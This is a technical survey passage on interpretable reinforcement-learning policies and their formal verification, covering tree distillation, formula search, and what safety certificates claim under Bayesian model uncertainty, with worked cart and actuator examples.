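The first step matters because a tree that makes mistakes ends up in states the teacher never visits, and it needs training data for those states too. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) found that students trained only on states the teacher visited did worse on classic control tasks and simulated robots.

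Bastani and colleagues justify the weighting in the third step with the example of a corridor where the teacher goes left in almost every state but must turn off at one particular state to collect its reward. A policy of always going left disagrees with the teacher only in that state, but it earns no reward. Always going right earns a reward nearly as large as the teacher's, even though it disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere. Weighting each disagreement by how much reward it loses therefore favours always going right, whereas counting disagreements would favour always going left.

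In the video game Pong, VIPER matched the teacher's perfect score with a tree of 769 nodes, while the same procedure without weights needed 7,967. For policies with a convex training loss, Bastani and colleagues also prove that the student's expected cost exceeds the teacher's by at most about Tε, where T is the number of steps and ε is the average weighted training error. This guarantee does not cover VIPER, because decision trees don't have a convex loss. VIPER's trees are also not the smallest possible, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023).

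### Why a tree is easier to verify

Each internal node of an ordinary decision tree compares one feature of the state with a threshold. The states that reach a given leaf satisfy the same comparisons, so they form a box with limits on some or all of the features. Within the box, the action is constant or, if the designer puts a linear rule in the leaf, a linear function of the state. A tree with 31 nodes has 16 leaves, so a verifier has 16 boxes to consider. A network with standard ReLU units is also piecewise linear, but it can have far more pieces, and the verifier must work out their slanted boundaries.

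One step-wise check finds the smallest change to a state that makes the policy choose a different action. For a tree, the verifier computes the distance from the state to every leaf with a different action and takes the smallest. This took just under 2.9 seconds per state for the 769-node Pong tree. For a comparable network, the verification tool Reluplex took 12 to 649 seconds on four states and did not finish the fifth within an hour. Kohler and colleagues object that the two measurements used very different software, which may account for part of the gap.

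Boxes also help in verifying whole trajectories. Bastani and colleagues built a toy version of Pong in which a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle guards the bottom of the screen. The ball's motion and the tree's behaviour are both piecewise linear, so each time step can be written as a set of statements of the form "if the state is in region i, the next state is this linear function of it". They chained these statements together for up to 40 steps, enough for the ball to fall and come back up, and used the solver Z3 to search for a starting state from which the paddle misses. If there is none, the controller never loses, because the same argument applies after every return. The check took less than five seconds.

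Proving that a simple policy is safe works only if the dynamics are also simple. The safety proof for balancing a pole on a cart used a linear approximation of the nonlinear dynamics and covered ten time steps. Safety is much harder to prove with a learned Bayesian neural network or Gaussian process model, even if the policy is simple.

### Searching formulas and trees directly

In *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017) searched for policies written as short formulas. They first trained neural networks on recorded transitions to predict how the state changes. A genetic algorithm then built random formulas from state variables, constants and operations, ran each on the learned model from a fixed set of starting states, and scored it by its total reward. It kept the best formulas, swapped parts between them and made small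 random changes to their constants. Each formula had a complexity score, in which a variable or an addition counts 1, a division 2 and an "if" 5. The search returned the best formula at each level of complexity, so engineers can see how much reward a more complex formula gains.

In one benchmark, a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The simplest successful formula has one variable and pushes the car in the direction it is already moving. More complex formulas had a median penalty of 41.8 on the learned model, compared with 41.0 for a neural policy whose complexity on the same scale would be 1,581.

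On the pole-balancing task, formulas with a complexity of 11 or more performed better on the true dynamics than the neural policy. Hein and colleagues suggest that the network had exploited errors in the learned model, and that the formulas were too simple to do the same. They also tried distillation, fitting formulas to the network's actions, but these formulas performed worse than the directly learned ones at almost every level of complexity, and their quality varied much more between runs.

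*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) shows how to search for decision trees with ordinary reinforcement learning. The method adds a lower and an upper bound for every feature to the state, starting with the widest range. Besides its normal actions, the agent can check whether a feature is above some value, which tightens one of the bounds and incurs a small penalty. A normal action moves the system and resets the bounds. The policy may use only the bounds, so it is always equivalent to a decision tree in which the checks are internal nodes and the normal actions are leaves. A neural network can learn this policy. The designer then extracts the exact tree by following both outcomes of every check, and no longer needs the network.

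In a task that requires making items in the right order, one version of this method matched VIPER's reward with an average tree depth of 3.9, compared with 6 for VIPER. A second task shows a more basic weakness of distillation. The agent drives on a road with one slightly slower lane and two faster lanes with potholes. A good driver with a detailed policy switches between the faster lanes. When Topin and colleagues limited tree depth, VIPER's trees still attempted the lane changes and hit potholes. The direct search found a policy that stayed in the slow lane and earned more reward.

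*Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts* (Akrour, Tateo and Peters, 2020) argues that a simple policy may need a different strategy from a complex one, such as crawling instead of running. Its policies compare the current state with a few recorded prototype states and blend the actions attached to them. Ten prototypes were enough for a simulated robot with 28 state variables to walk. A default action takes over when the current state is far from every prototype, so a reader can tell when the state is unfamiliar.

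### From one model to a posterior

Hein and colleagues used a single learned model, although they mention BNNs and GPs as possible replacements, and Topin and colleagues trained in the environment itself. To search against a posterior, a designer can draw models M₁, …, M_K from it and give each policy π the score

(1/K) Σ J(π, Mₖ)

where J(π, Mₖ) is the policy's expected result in model k. Each model should stay fixed for a whole run, as q does on the ramp.

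Switching to a new draw of q at every move made almost no difference to the cart's predicted success after eight test moves, but it can change which policy the search selects. Suppose the cart has now slid once in twelve test moves on the new lane, so the posterior mean of q is 1/7. A fixed policy chooses one lane for the start cell and one for the middle cell, so there are four policies. The table shows each policy's probability of success under both treatments of q.

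| Lane at the start | Lane in the middle | New q drawn at every move | One unknown q for the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| old | old | 0.815 | 0.815 |
| old | new | 0.817 | 0.811 |
| new | old | 0.822 | 0.823 |
| new | new | 0.825 | 0.819 |

If the simulator draws a new q at every move, the search selects the new lane in both cells. If it uses one unknown q for all moves, which correctly describes the ramp, the search selects the new lane at the start and the old lane in the middle. Taking the new lane twice exposes the cart to the same unknown risk twice, and the loss if q is high then exceeds the gain if q is low.

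The average also doesn't show the considerable risk that the new lane is worse than the old one. That still has a 40% posterior probability, and if it is true, all three policies that use the new lane do worse than the current rule. *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization* (2023) constrains this kind of risk during the search by limiting the posterior expected value of ACRisk, which measures the chance that a new rule leads to worse outcomes than the existing one. If the cart's engineers limited the probability of doing worse to 5%, they would have to stay with the old lane until 17 more test moves had passed without a slide.

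The paper applies the method to the system that the US military used to assess security during the Vietnam War, with posteriors from GPs and from Bayesian causal forests, which combine many trees. This application concerns separate assessments, not a system that moves from state to state. The paper cites earlier work by Delage and Mannor on MDPs, which uses a Gaussian model of the rewards to find policies that have low regret with high posterior probability. A constraint of this kind protects people only relative to the current rule, so if that rule is dangerous, a new one can satisfy the constraint and be dangerous too.

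### Measuring readability and its cost

Searches that favour simple policies need a way to measure simplicity. Kohler and colleagues tested two measures on about 40,000 small policies distilled from existing neural networks. The policies were linear rules, decision trees, trees that split on weighted sums of features, and networks with at most 16 units in each of two layers. They translated each policy into plain Python without loops or array operations, so that the format favoured no type. They measured how long each program took to compute one action, as a proxy for the effort of working out a decision by hand, and its size in bytes, as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it.

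The two measures ranked the policies differently. Trees were faster than networks because each decision uses only one path through the tree, but a network could be shorter than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The reward lost by using a simpler policy depended on the task. The best compromise between reward and simplicity was a small network in a lunar landing task and a tree in Pong. None of the small policies solved the game Seaquest, which has 180 state variables.

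Kohler and colleagues also timed the verification of small networks on randomly generated properties and found that it was much faster for networks that were simpler on either measure. The study had no human participants. Its proxies led to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, which is indirect evidence for them.

Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar (2025), in *BASIL*, use a simpler measure. Their policies are ordered lists of rules, and the first rule whose conditions all hold determines the action. An evolutionary search maximises

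average reward − λ × number of conditions

where λ sets the price of each condition. The search also keeps an archive of the best lists of different lengths and with different thresholds. For balancing a pole, it found one rule with two conditions that earned the maximum reward of 500, in under four seconds. A deep Q-network with over 30,000 parameters needed 63 seconds for the same result. On the car-in-a-valley task, BASIL scored −88.7 and the network −108.2. These figures describe individual runs, and the network's score dates from when it first passed the success threshold of −110, so they are weak evidence that rule lists perform better.

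The published rule list for the car also shows that a count of conditions can overstate a policy's complexity. The list has five rules and seven conditions. The third rule covers all positions above 0.30 and the fourth covers all positions below 0.60, so the fifth can never apply. The benchmark caps the car's speed at 0.07 and ends the run at position 0.5, so the third rule has almost no effect either. The remaining behaviour is "push right when moving right, otherwise push left", which is essentially the one-variable formula that Hein and colleagues had found. The penalty on conditions did not remove the redundant rules, so a reader has to work through them to see how simple the policy is.

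Tests with people address the question more directly. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) gave participants a policy and a state from a video game and asked them to work out the action. This tests whether people can simulate the policy, but not whether its inputs are meaningful. For games, ReShap's trees use 16 features that a neural network extracts from the screen, so someone can follow every comparison correctly without knowing what any of the features represents.

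### Failures in rare states

Distillation can introduce failures that the teacher does not have. In toy Pong, the 31-node tree played perfectly in 50 trial games, but Z3 found starting positions near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and may miss the ball. The original network did not have this failure, although Bastani and colleagues could not rule out other failures in the network. At 95% confidence, 50 perfect games exclude only loss rates above about 6%.

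VIPER's weighting only partly solves this problem, because it gives more influence to critical states in the data but has no effect on those that no run has reached. Direct search has the same weakness because it also scores policies on a finite number of runs. Running the policies in many models drawn from the posterior would cover more states, but could still miss a dangerous state that occurs only in improbable models.

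A better safeguard is to verify the policy that will run, whatever its teacher did. The researchers located the region where the tree for toy Pong chose a bad action, added one node at the top to handle it, and proved that no counterexamples remained. Such a repair is much harder in a network, where changing one weight can affect behaviour everywhere. But the proof required a model of the game, which they didn't have for the original Atari Pong, so there they could check only how robust individual decisions were.

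### One policy from many models

The posterior may support several quite different policies, which a single tree does not show. For the cart, there is a 60% probability that the new lane is better in both cells and a 40% probability that the old lane is. No value of q makes "new lane at the start, old lane in the middle" the best of the four policies, yet it has the highest average. A reader could easily conclude from this policy that the lanes behave differently in the two cells, when the policy is a compromise between two possibilities.

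Publishing a distribution over trees would be more informative, but the cart still has to take one lane. The designer can instead publish the chosen policy, its range of results across the posterior draws, and how often each alternative would have been better. For the cart, one sentence giving the 60% and 40% figures would be enough to prevent the misunderstanding.

Hein and colleagues provide a partial example for larger problems. They ran their search ten times on the pole-balancing task and charted the resulting formulas side by side. The formulas used the same variables, with largely the same ratios between their coefficients, and this comparison helps an expert see which parts of a formula are stable. However, every run used the same learned model, so the agreement shows only that the search is reliable. Repeating the search on separate draws from a posterior would show which parts also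 remain stable under uncertainty about the system.

### Trees too large to read

A very deep tree is not simulatable, a criticism that *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes of VIPER's trees in particular. For a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and still scored slightly lower than the network (4,014 versus 4,189). *Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) cites reports of the same problem from the 1980s, when chess experts struggled to understand a program whose explanation was a complex decision tree.

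The objection is strongest for someone who wants to understand the whole policy. Explaining one decision is much easier, since the 769-node Pong tree uses at most 16 comparisons to choose an action. Verification time grew roughly in proportion to the number of nodes. Checking the robustness of one decision took under 3 seconds for that tree and 36 to 40 seconds for a tree with 7,967 nodes. A tree that is far too large for a person to read can therefore still be practical to verify.

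Designers who need a tree small enough to read should limit its size during the search instead of hoping that a small one will emerge. Topin and colleagues set a maximum depth. Roth and colleagues' algorithm splits a leaf only if the split would raise the expected reward by more than a threshold. On a robot navigation task, its trees had about a tenth as many nodes as those of an earlier method and earned more reward. If no tree within the limit performs well enough, the designer can use a larger tree that only a verifier can check in full. Alternatively, the designer can keep the network and add a readable shield, a component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions at run time.

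## What does a safety certificate claim when the model is uncertain?

When the designer has a posterior over many models, "safe with high probability" can mean at least five different things. For the cart on the ramp, the certified probability of success ranges from 0.31 to 0.74, depending on which meaning is used.

### Five claims and their order

Let s(M) be the probability that a policy meets its specification in model M, and let p be the required probability. The table applies each claim to the policy "always take the new lane" after one slide in eight test moves. The last column gives the highest p that the engineers could certify.

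| Claim | Formula | Highest p for the cart |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Resampled average | s(M̄) ≥ p, where M̄ has the posterior mean transition probabilities | 0.742 |
| (b) Fixed-model average | E[s(M)] ≥ p over the posterior | 0.738 |
| (c) Posterior share | Pr(s(M) ≥ p) ≥ 1 − δ over the posterior | 0.41 (δ = 5%) |
| (d) Worst case over a set | s(M) ≥ p for every M in a set C | 0.31 (C: q up to 0.5) |
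| (e) Repeated-data guarantee | Pr(false certificate) ≤ δ over datasets, for every possible true M | 0.35 (δ = 5%) |

Running the averaged model M̄ is the same as drawing a new model from the posterior at every step, whereas the fixed-model average draws one model and keeps it for the whole run. The posterior share gives a level that most models reach but does not measure how far the others fall below it. For the cart, 95% of the posterior lies below q = 0.43, and at that value the policy succeeds with probability 0.41. The worst case is taken over a set C of models, without assigning them probabilities. Here C comes from an assumed engineering limit of 0.5 on q.

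The repeated-data guarantee treats the true system as fixed and the data as random. If the engineers repeated the eight test moves many times, the certificate would be false in at most 5% of the repetitions, whatever the true q is. They can achieve this by assuming the largest q that would still produce one slide or fewer with at least 5% probability. That q is 0.47, which gives the policy a 0.35 probability of success.

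Three of the claims can be ordered from strongest to weakest. If a policy reaches p in every model of a set that holds a share 1 − δ of the posterior, the posterior-share claim follows. That claim implies a fixed-model average of at least p(1 − δ), because s(M) cannot be negative in the remaining models. But a high average guarantees little about individual models, since by Markov's inequality an average of 0.999 ensures only that at least 90% of the posterior has a success probability above 0.99.

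The repeated-data guarantee is not part of this order because it concerns a different source of randomness. The resampled average is not part of it either, which is more surprising because it closely resembles the fixed-model average.

### An actuator that always works or never works

Suppose an actuator either works at every attempt, with probability 0.98, or has a fault and never works, with probability 0.02. Both averages predict that the next attempt will succeed with probability 0.98, so no test of one-step predictions can tell them apart. They disagree as soon as a task needs several attempts:

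| Requirement | Fault stays fixed | Fault redrawn at each attempt |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success in three attempts | 0.98 | 0.999992 |
| Ten successes in a row | 0.98 | 0.817 |
| Three attempts all end the same way | 1 | 0.941 |

Redrawing the fault overstates safety in the first row, because it lets a broken actuator recover between attempts. The predicted chance of failure is 0.000008, but the correct value is 0.02, which is 2,500 times higher. Redrawing understates safety in the second row, because it gives a working actuator ten chances to break.

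The third row could describe a load that is safe if all three of its clamps open or none do. Both possible actuators are certain to meet this requirement, so the worst-case probability over the two models is 1, but the resampled average is 0.941. A guarantee that holds for every model may therefore not hold for the resampled average.

The two averages differ in whether they update the belief after a hypothetical event. After one hypothetical failure, Bayes' rule makes the fault certain, and the fixed-model average uses that updated belief for the second attempt, while the resampled average goes back to 0.98. A Bayes-adaptive MDP updates the belief at each step, so a policy's value in it is a fixed-model average.

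### Resampling in published methods

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks*, certify policies against a BNN model of the dynamics. They resample the weights at each time step instead of keeping them fixed during a trajectory (Remark 1). The next state then depends only on the current state and action, so they can work backwards over physical states alone. With fixed weights, every past transition would be evidence about the weights, and the state would have to include a belief about them.

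The paper's lower bounds are sound for the resampled process. The actuator example implies, although the paper does not show this, that a sound lower bound on the resampled average can lie above the average for a system whose unknowns stay fixed, even if the posterior is exactly right. The certificate would then be too optimistic about the real machine, despite being valid for the model.

Remark 1 describes resampling as common in the literature and cites work by Depeweg and colleagues, but that precedent is mixed. In *Learning and Policy Search in Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Bayesian Neural Networks* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2016), the first line of the expected-cost formula averages over the weights separately at each step, but the next line and the algorithm draw one set of weights for each simulated run.

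Resampling is conservative in one simple case. If every step must go well and all steps share the same unknown chance of doing so, the average of that chance to the nth power is at least the nth power of its average. A designer cannot rely on this in general, because a constant error can also push a system steadily in one direction. Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, illustrate this with the system

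x′ = 0.95x + θ + noise

where θ is an unknown offset. They simulated 20,000 trajectories with a constant θ and 20,000 with a new θ at each step, and the second group spread out much less. The formula shows by how much. In the long run, a constant θ contributes 400 times its own variance to x, while a redrawn θ contributes only 10.3 times, because its errors partly cancel. A controller that has to stay between two walls would look far safer under resampling than it is.

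Smaller time steps make this worse. Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022), in *The Past Does Matter*, study the equation dx/dt = −ax + B with an unknown constant B of variance β. The true long-run variance of x is β/a². A step-by-step prediction that treats the current state as independent of B gives

(β/a²) · ah/(2 − ah)

where h is the step size. With ah = 0.1 this is 5% of the true variance, and with ah = 0.01 it is 0.5%. An engineer who refines the time step to get a more accurate prediction gets a more overconfident one.

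Hewing and colleagues avoid the error by adding each simulated state to the GP's data before drawing the next one, so the whole trajectory is consistent with one function. The computation required grows with the cube of the number of steps. They also draw approximate functions built from a limited number of terms, which takes less computation and gave nearly identical results in their examples. According to *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025), recursive one-step-ahead predictions still neglect the correlations between steps, and sampling whole trajectories becomes difficult over long horizons.

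Ordinary performance tests may not reveal errors in how uncertainty is propagated. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) represents model uncertainty with an ensemble of five networks. It compares picking a new network at each step with keeping one network for the whole simulated trajectory. Only keeping one network makes it possible to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. The propagation method affected task reward much less than the choice of model did. But average reward is a poor test of a safety prediction, which depends on rare trajectories.

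Errors in propagation can also make predictions too cautious. *HopCast* (2025) tested a method that merged all the networks' predictions into one Gaussian at each step and then drew new states from it, which produced intervals that were much too wide. A designer therefore cannot correct for resampling with a fixed safety margin. A cleaner solution is to identify the unknowns that stay constant during a run and hold them constant in the model. These usually include the weight of the load, but not gusts of wind, which can change at every step.

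### One machine or a whole fleet

Keeping the model fixed removes one error, but the result is still an average. The four-step policy "use the unknown action until it first fails, then use the known one" shows what an average can hide. For a given success probability θ of the unknown action, the expected number of successes is

1.8 + 0.4θ + 0.4θ² + 0.4θ³ + θ⁴

| θ | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
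|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected successes | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.21 | 2.40 | 2.99 | 4.00 |

The policy averages 2.433 successes over the uniform prior, just above the known action's 2.400. But it does worse than the known action whenever θ is below 0.6, which has prior probability 0.6. It averages 2.02 successes in those cases, and its overall average is higher because it averages 3.06 in the other 40%.

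Suppose the policy must do at least as well as the known action. It passes on the fixed-model average, but its posterior share is only 40%, and its worst case is 1.8 successes, when θ is 0. These figures are consistent, and which one matters depends on how many machines share the same θ.

An owner who runs one machine once and cares only about the expected number of successes has good reason to use the average. Suppose instead that an operator runs the policy on 10,000 machines. If each machine's θ is drawn independently from the prior, good and bad values balance out. The expected total is 24,333 successes with a standard deviation of 109, so the fleet has a 99.9% chance of beating the 24,000 expected from the known action. If all the machines share one θ because they have the same part or software, the fleet has about a 60% chance of falling below 24,000, and in the worst case it gets about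 18,000.

The same contrast applies to actuator failures. If each of 1,000 machines has an independent 2% chance of being broken, about 20 are broken. If they all share one possible design fault, there is a 2% chance that all 1,000 are broken. The expected number of broken machines is 20 in both cases, and the fixed-model average for each machine is also the same, but a hospital or a power grid might survive the first case and not the second.

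A shared unknown also has an advantage, because each machine's results are evidence about all the others. If the operator started with 100 machines, the operator could estimate θ from the results of their first actions with a standard error of at most 0.05, then choose the better action for the rest. The Bayes-optimal policy for a single machine does not take this into account.

### Optimising for the worst cases

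Designers who don't want to rely on the average over all outcomes can optimise the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α, which is the average result over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 1 it is the ordinary expectation, and smaller values make the policy more cautious. Over the worst 20% of runs, the four-step policy averages 0.84 successes and the known action 0.98, so CVaR at α = 0.2 favours the known action, while the expectation favours the four-step policy.

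*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) applies CVaR to the total reward in a BAMDP. Rigter et al. prove that this is equivalent to the expected reward against an adversary that can raise the probability of bad models, bad transitions within each model, or both. Together, these changes can increase the probability of any history by at most a factor of 1/α. The objective therefore covers both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Their planner extends BAMCP by giving the adversary its own moves in the search tree.

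One test is a betting game. The agent starts with 10 units of money and has six rounds, each with the same unknown chance of winning. The prior mean of that chance is 10/11. The table shows results over 2,000 simulated games, each with a true chance drawn from the prior.

| Planner | Average over the worst 3% | Overall average |
|---|---|---|
| BAMCP, which maximises the expectation | 0.00 | 59.36 |
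| Risk-averse planner, α = 0.03 | 9.98 | 10.00 |
| Risk-averse value iteration on the averaged model, α = 0.03 | 0.00 | 15.72 |

In the last row, resampling caused real losses. That planner was also set to protect the worst 3% of games, but it used the averaged chance of winning. Rigter and colleagues say it failed because averaging underestimates the probability of repeated losses. Six losses in a row have a probability of about 1 in 1.8 million under the averaged model, compared with 1 in 54 if the chance of winning is unknown but fixed.

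The cautious planner gives up nearly all of the possible winnings in return for its protection. The tradeoff was less extreme in a driving task, where the planner raised the average over the worst 3% from 5.6 to 23.5 and lowered the overall average from 50.2 to 29.6.

This approach has several limits as an answer to the problem of averages. The CVaR of a single run is the same whether faults are shared or independent, because each machine faces the same distribution of results either way. A fleet operator would have to apply CVaR to the fleet's total result, or to the expected result under each model. The outcome also depends on α. At α = 0.2, the adversary can make any event at most five times as likely, so a model with disastrous results but a posterior probability of 0.001 has little influence.

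The risk calculation can also be wrong. A popular scheme from 2015, which Rigter and colleagues extend to BAMDPs, adds a risk level to the state to track how much of the adversary's budget is left. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the scheme misses the best policy however finely it divides the risk levels, and lists the Bayes-adaptive version among those affected. The scheme lets the policy choose its actions knowing how the adversary has divided its budget, which it won't know in the real system. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) proves that the resulting value is an upper bound on the policy's true CVaR, so it can overstate safety.

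The results in the table come from simulated games, so this flaw does not invalidate them, but the planner's own estimate cannot serve as a certificate. Hau and colleagues prove that the decomposition is correct for evaluating a fixed policy whose actions do not depend on the adversary's choices. A designer can therefore search with an imperfect method and compute the CVaR of the finished policy separately. The search still takes a lot of computation because the planner has to compute a posterior at every node of the tree, which rules out complex priors.

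### Credible and confidence statements

The posterior share is a credible statement, a probability about the system given the data at hand. The repeated-data guarantee is a confidence statement, about how often a procedure errs. People easily confuse the two. Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints*, let the user specify a required probability of safety and a required confidence. They define confidence as a limit on the rates of false positive and false negative verdicts, which is a confidence statement, but their algorithm computes a credible one. It runs the policy repeatedly, updates a uniform prior on its success probability, and stops once the share of the posterior above or below the required probability reaches the required confidence.

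Suppose the requirement is a success probability of 0.8 with 90% confidence. A policy whose true probability is 0.85 fails its first run 15% of the time. After that failure, 96% of the posterior lies below 0.8, so the algorithm rejects the policy immediately. The algorithm should reject a policy whose true probability is 0.79, but it accepts it at least 13.8% of the time, after ten straight successes or after 16 successes and one failure. Both error rates exceed the promised 10%.

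The posterior is still correct if the policies engineers submit have success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the prior assumes. In that case, at least 90% of the policies the algorithm accepts will meet the requirement, even though it checks after every run, which would normally inflate the error rate of a frequentist test. But this guarantee doesn't imply that, for every success probability, the algorithm errs on at most 10% of the policies with that probability.

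An engineer deciding whether to run one machine tonight needs the Bayesian statement, which gives the probability that the machine is safe given the one dataset available. A guarantee over repeated datasets may not help, because it also counts datasets that never occurred. In an extreme case, a procedure that ignores the data and issues certificates at random 5% of the time satisfies that guarantee with δ = 5%. A Bayesian analysis can also use the years of records that went into the prior.

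A regulator who certifies products from many companies has good reason to ask for the frequentist guarantee. Each company chooses its own prior, and an optimistic one makes a certificate easier to get. The frequentist guarantee does not depend on that choice because it limits errors for every possible true system. Checking it requires estimating how the result would vary with new data, which the spread of an ensemble does not necessarily show. An ordinary deep ensemble trains several networks on the same dataset, so its members differ only through randomness in training. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) separates the effect of new data from that of training randomness by training ensembles on many resampled copies of the data.

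But the frequentist error rate is not the share of certified designs that are unsafe. Suppose companies submit 1,000 designs, of which 900 are unsafe. A procedure that wrongly certifies 5% of unsafe designs and correctly certifies 80% of safe ones would issue 125 certificates, and 45 of them (36%) would be false. To calculate that percentage, the regulator needs a prior estimate of how many submitted designs are unsafe.

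## How is a policy certified against a learned Bayesian model?

The cart's success probability is a short formula because the ramp has four cells and one unknown number. A robot has continuous positions and velocities, and its learned model may be a neural network with hundreds of uncertain weights. Nobody can write down the exact success probability of such a system, so verifiers compute a lower bound. Researchers have done this for BNNs, GPs and equations with unknown coefficients. All three methods divide the state space into a grid of cells, and the size of the grid largely determines which systems they can handle.

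### Working backward from the goal

Wicker and colleagues consider a system whose next state is the output of a BNN plus Gaussian noise. Let V_k(x) be the probability that a policy π meets a reach-avoid specification with a limit of N steps, starting from state x at step k. At the final step, this is 1 inside the goal and 0 everywhere else. At earlier steps, it is 1 in the goal, 0 in unsafe states, and otherwise

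V_k(x) = ∫ V_{k+1}(x′) p(x′ | x, π_k(x)) dx′

where p is the posterior predictive distribution. The recursion uses this distribution at every step, so it computes a resampled average.

The same recursion gives the cart's success probability of 0.742 in the new lane, where the predictive probability of climbing is 0.8. With two moves left, the cart succeeds from the start with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. With three moves left, it succeeds from the middle cell with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.928, because a slide still leaves time for two climbs. With four moves left, it succeeds from the start with probability 0.8 × 0.928 ≈ 0.742.

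For a BNN the integral has no closed form, and there are infinitely many states. Wicker and colleagues therefore compute a single lower bound K_k(q) on V_k(x) for all states x in each cell q. They set K_N to 1 for cells inside the goal and 0 for the rest, then work backward as before.

### One step for one cell

In its simplest form, the algorithm updates a cell as follows:

1. Set a threshold v, equal to the highest value of K_{k+1} among the neighbouring cells.
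2. Draw a weight vector from the posterior and widen it into a box by adding a margin on both sides of every weight.
3. Compute a box that contains every next state the system could reach from this cell, for any weights in the weight box and any noise within a fixed range.
4. Accept the weight box if K_{k+1} is at least v everywhere in that box of next states.
5. Repeat for many draws, then add up the posterior probability of the accepted boxes, counting overlaps once.

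The bound is then

K_k(q) = v × ηⁿ × (posterior probability of the accepted boxes)

where n is the number of state variables and η is the probability that the noise in one variable stays within the fixed range. Suppose there are two state variables, η is 0.99, the threshold is 0.8 and the accepted boxes hold 90% of the posterior. The cell's bound is 0.8 × 0.99² × 0.9 ≈ 0.706.

This calculation adds nothing for the other 10% of the posterior, even if most of those weights lead to cells with a value of 0.79. A finer version divides the range from 0 to 1 into several intervals and counts the weights that lead to each. If another 6% of the posterior leads to values between 0.5 and 0.8, the finer version adds 0.5 × 0.99² × 0.06, which raises the bound to 0.735.

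In the lower bound, each group of weights has to count at the lower edge of its interval. The paper's theorem on designing policies prints the upper edge, which must be a slip, since the definition of the bound and the certification algorithm both use the lower edge. With the upper edge, weights in the example that lead to values between 0.8 and 1 would count as 1, and the "lower bound" would be at least 0.882 even if the true probability were close to 0.706.

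The third step uses interval arithmetic. Suppose a unit in the network has an input between 0.4 and 0.5, a weight between 0.9 and 1.1, and a bias between −0.1 and 0. The weighted input plus the bias then lies between 0.26 and 0.55. The activation function is increasing, so applying it to these two numbers gives the range of the unit's output. The verifier repeats this layer by layer. If the policy is also a neural network, the verifier first uses the same method to find the range of actions the policy can choose within the cell. This is unnecessary if the policy is a lookup table with one action per cell.

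Interval arithmetic is sound but loose, because it does not track how quantities are related. Two units may always have nearly equal outputs because they depend on the same input, yet the calculation allows one to be at its highest while the other is at its lowest. This looseness grows with each layer.

The margin around the weights involves a similar tradeoff. A network with six inputs, 50 hidden units and four outputs has 554 weights and biases. If their posterior is a set of independent Gaussians, a box that extends two standard deviations either side of every mean contains less than one part in 100 billion of the posterior probability. At four standard deviations, it contains about 97%, but the box of next states becomes much wider and may fail the check. In 2021 experiments, Wicker and colleagues found that larger margins improved the bound, but warned that too large a margin makes it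 worse.

The main experiments in the later paper represented the posterior by a list of 250 or 500 sampled networks. The probability of a box is then the share of those networks inside it, so narrow boxes can be enough. However, the certificate applies to the list, which only approximates the posterior.

### What the noise factor costs

The factor ηⁿ counts all noise outside the fixed range as failure, and the recursion applies it at every step. With four state variables and η at 0.99, each step multiplies the bound by at most 0.961. The bound is therefore at most 0.669 for a state that needs ten steps to reach the goal and at most 0.134 for one that needs 50, even if the policy never fails.

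Wicker and colleagues used these values of n and η with a horizon of 50 steps. The horizon is a maximum, so a state six steps from the goal incurs the loss only six times. At the highest speed in their setup, the controlled object crosses almost nine cells per step, so many starting cells could be close enough to the goal for a useful bound.

Designers can reduce the loss by raising η. With η = 0.999, the noise factor is still 0.819 after 50 steps, and the noise range has to be only 28% wider. The bound is sound for any η, so a verifier can try several values and keep the best result.

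### Designing a policy for its certificate

The recursion can also choose the actions. At each step and in each cell, the algorithm computes the bound for every action on a list and keeps the action with the highest bound. Wicker and colleagues call the result a maximally certified policy. It maximises the bound, which may not maximise the true probability of success.

They tested this on a point mass, described by two position and two velocity variables, that the policy pushes towards a goal. The first layout has one obstacle, the second has three, and the third, called Zigzag, has five interleaved triangles. For each layout, they first learned a policy by ordinary model-based reinforcement learning, then synthesised a new one by testing 100 actions in every cell. The table compares the two policies. "Certified cells" are those with any bound above zero.

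| Layout | Policy | Successful simulated runs | Average bound | Certified cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | learned | 78.9% | 0.212 | 63.9% |
| First | synthesised | 94% | 0.789 | 80.8% |
| Second | learned | 80.5% | 0.192 | 48.4% |
| Second | synthesised | 94% | 0.597 | 62.4% |
| Zigzag | learned | 81.5% | 0.189 | 19.3% |
| Zigzag | synthesised | 100% | 0.710 | 91.0% |

The average bound rose three- to fourfold, although the paper's introduction claims an eight- to ninefold increase on one benchmark. Training took about 10 minutes, certification 6 hours and synthesis 8 hours on 90 logical processor cores.

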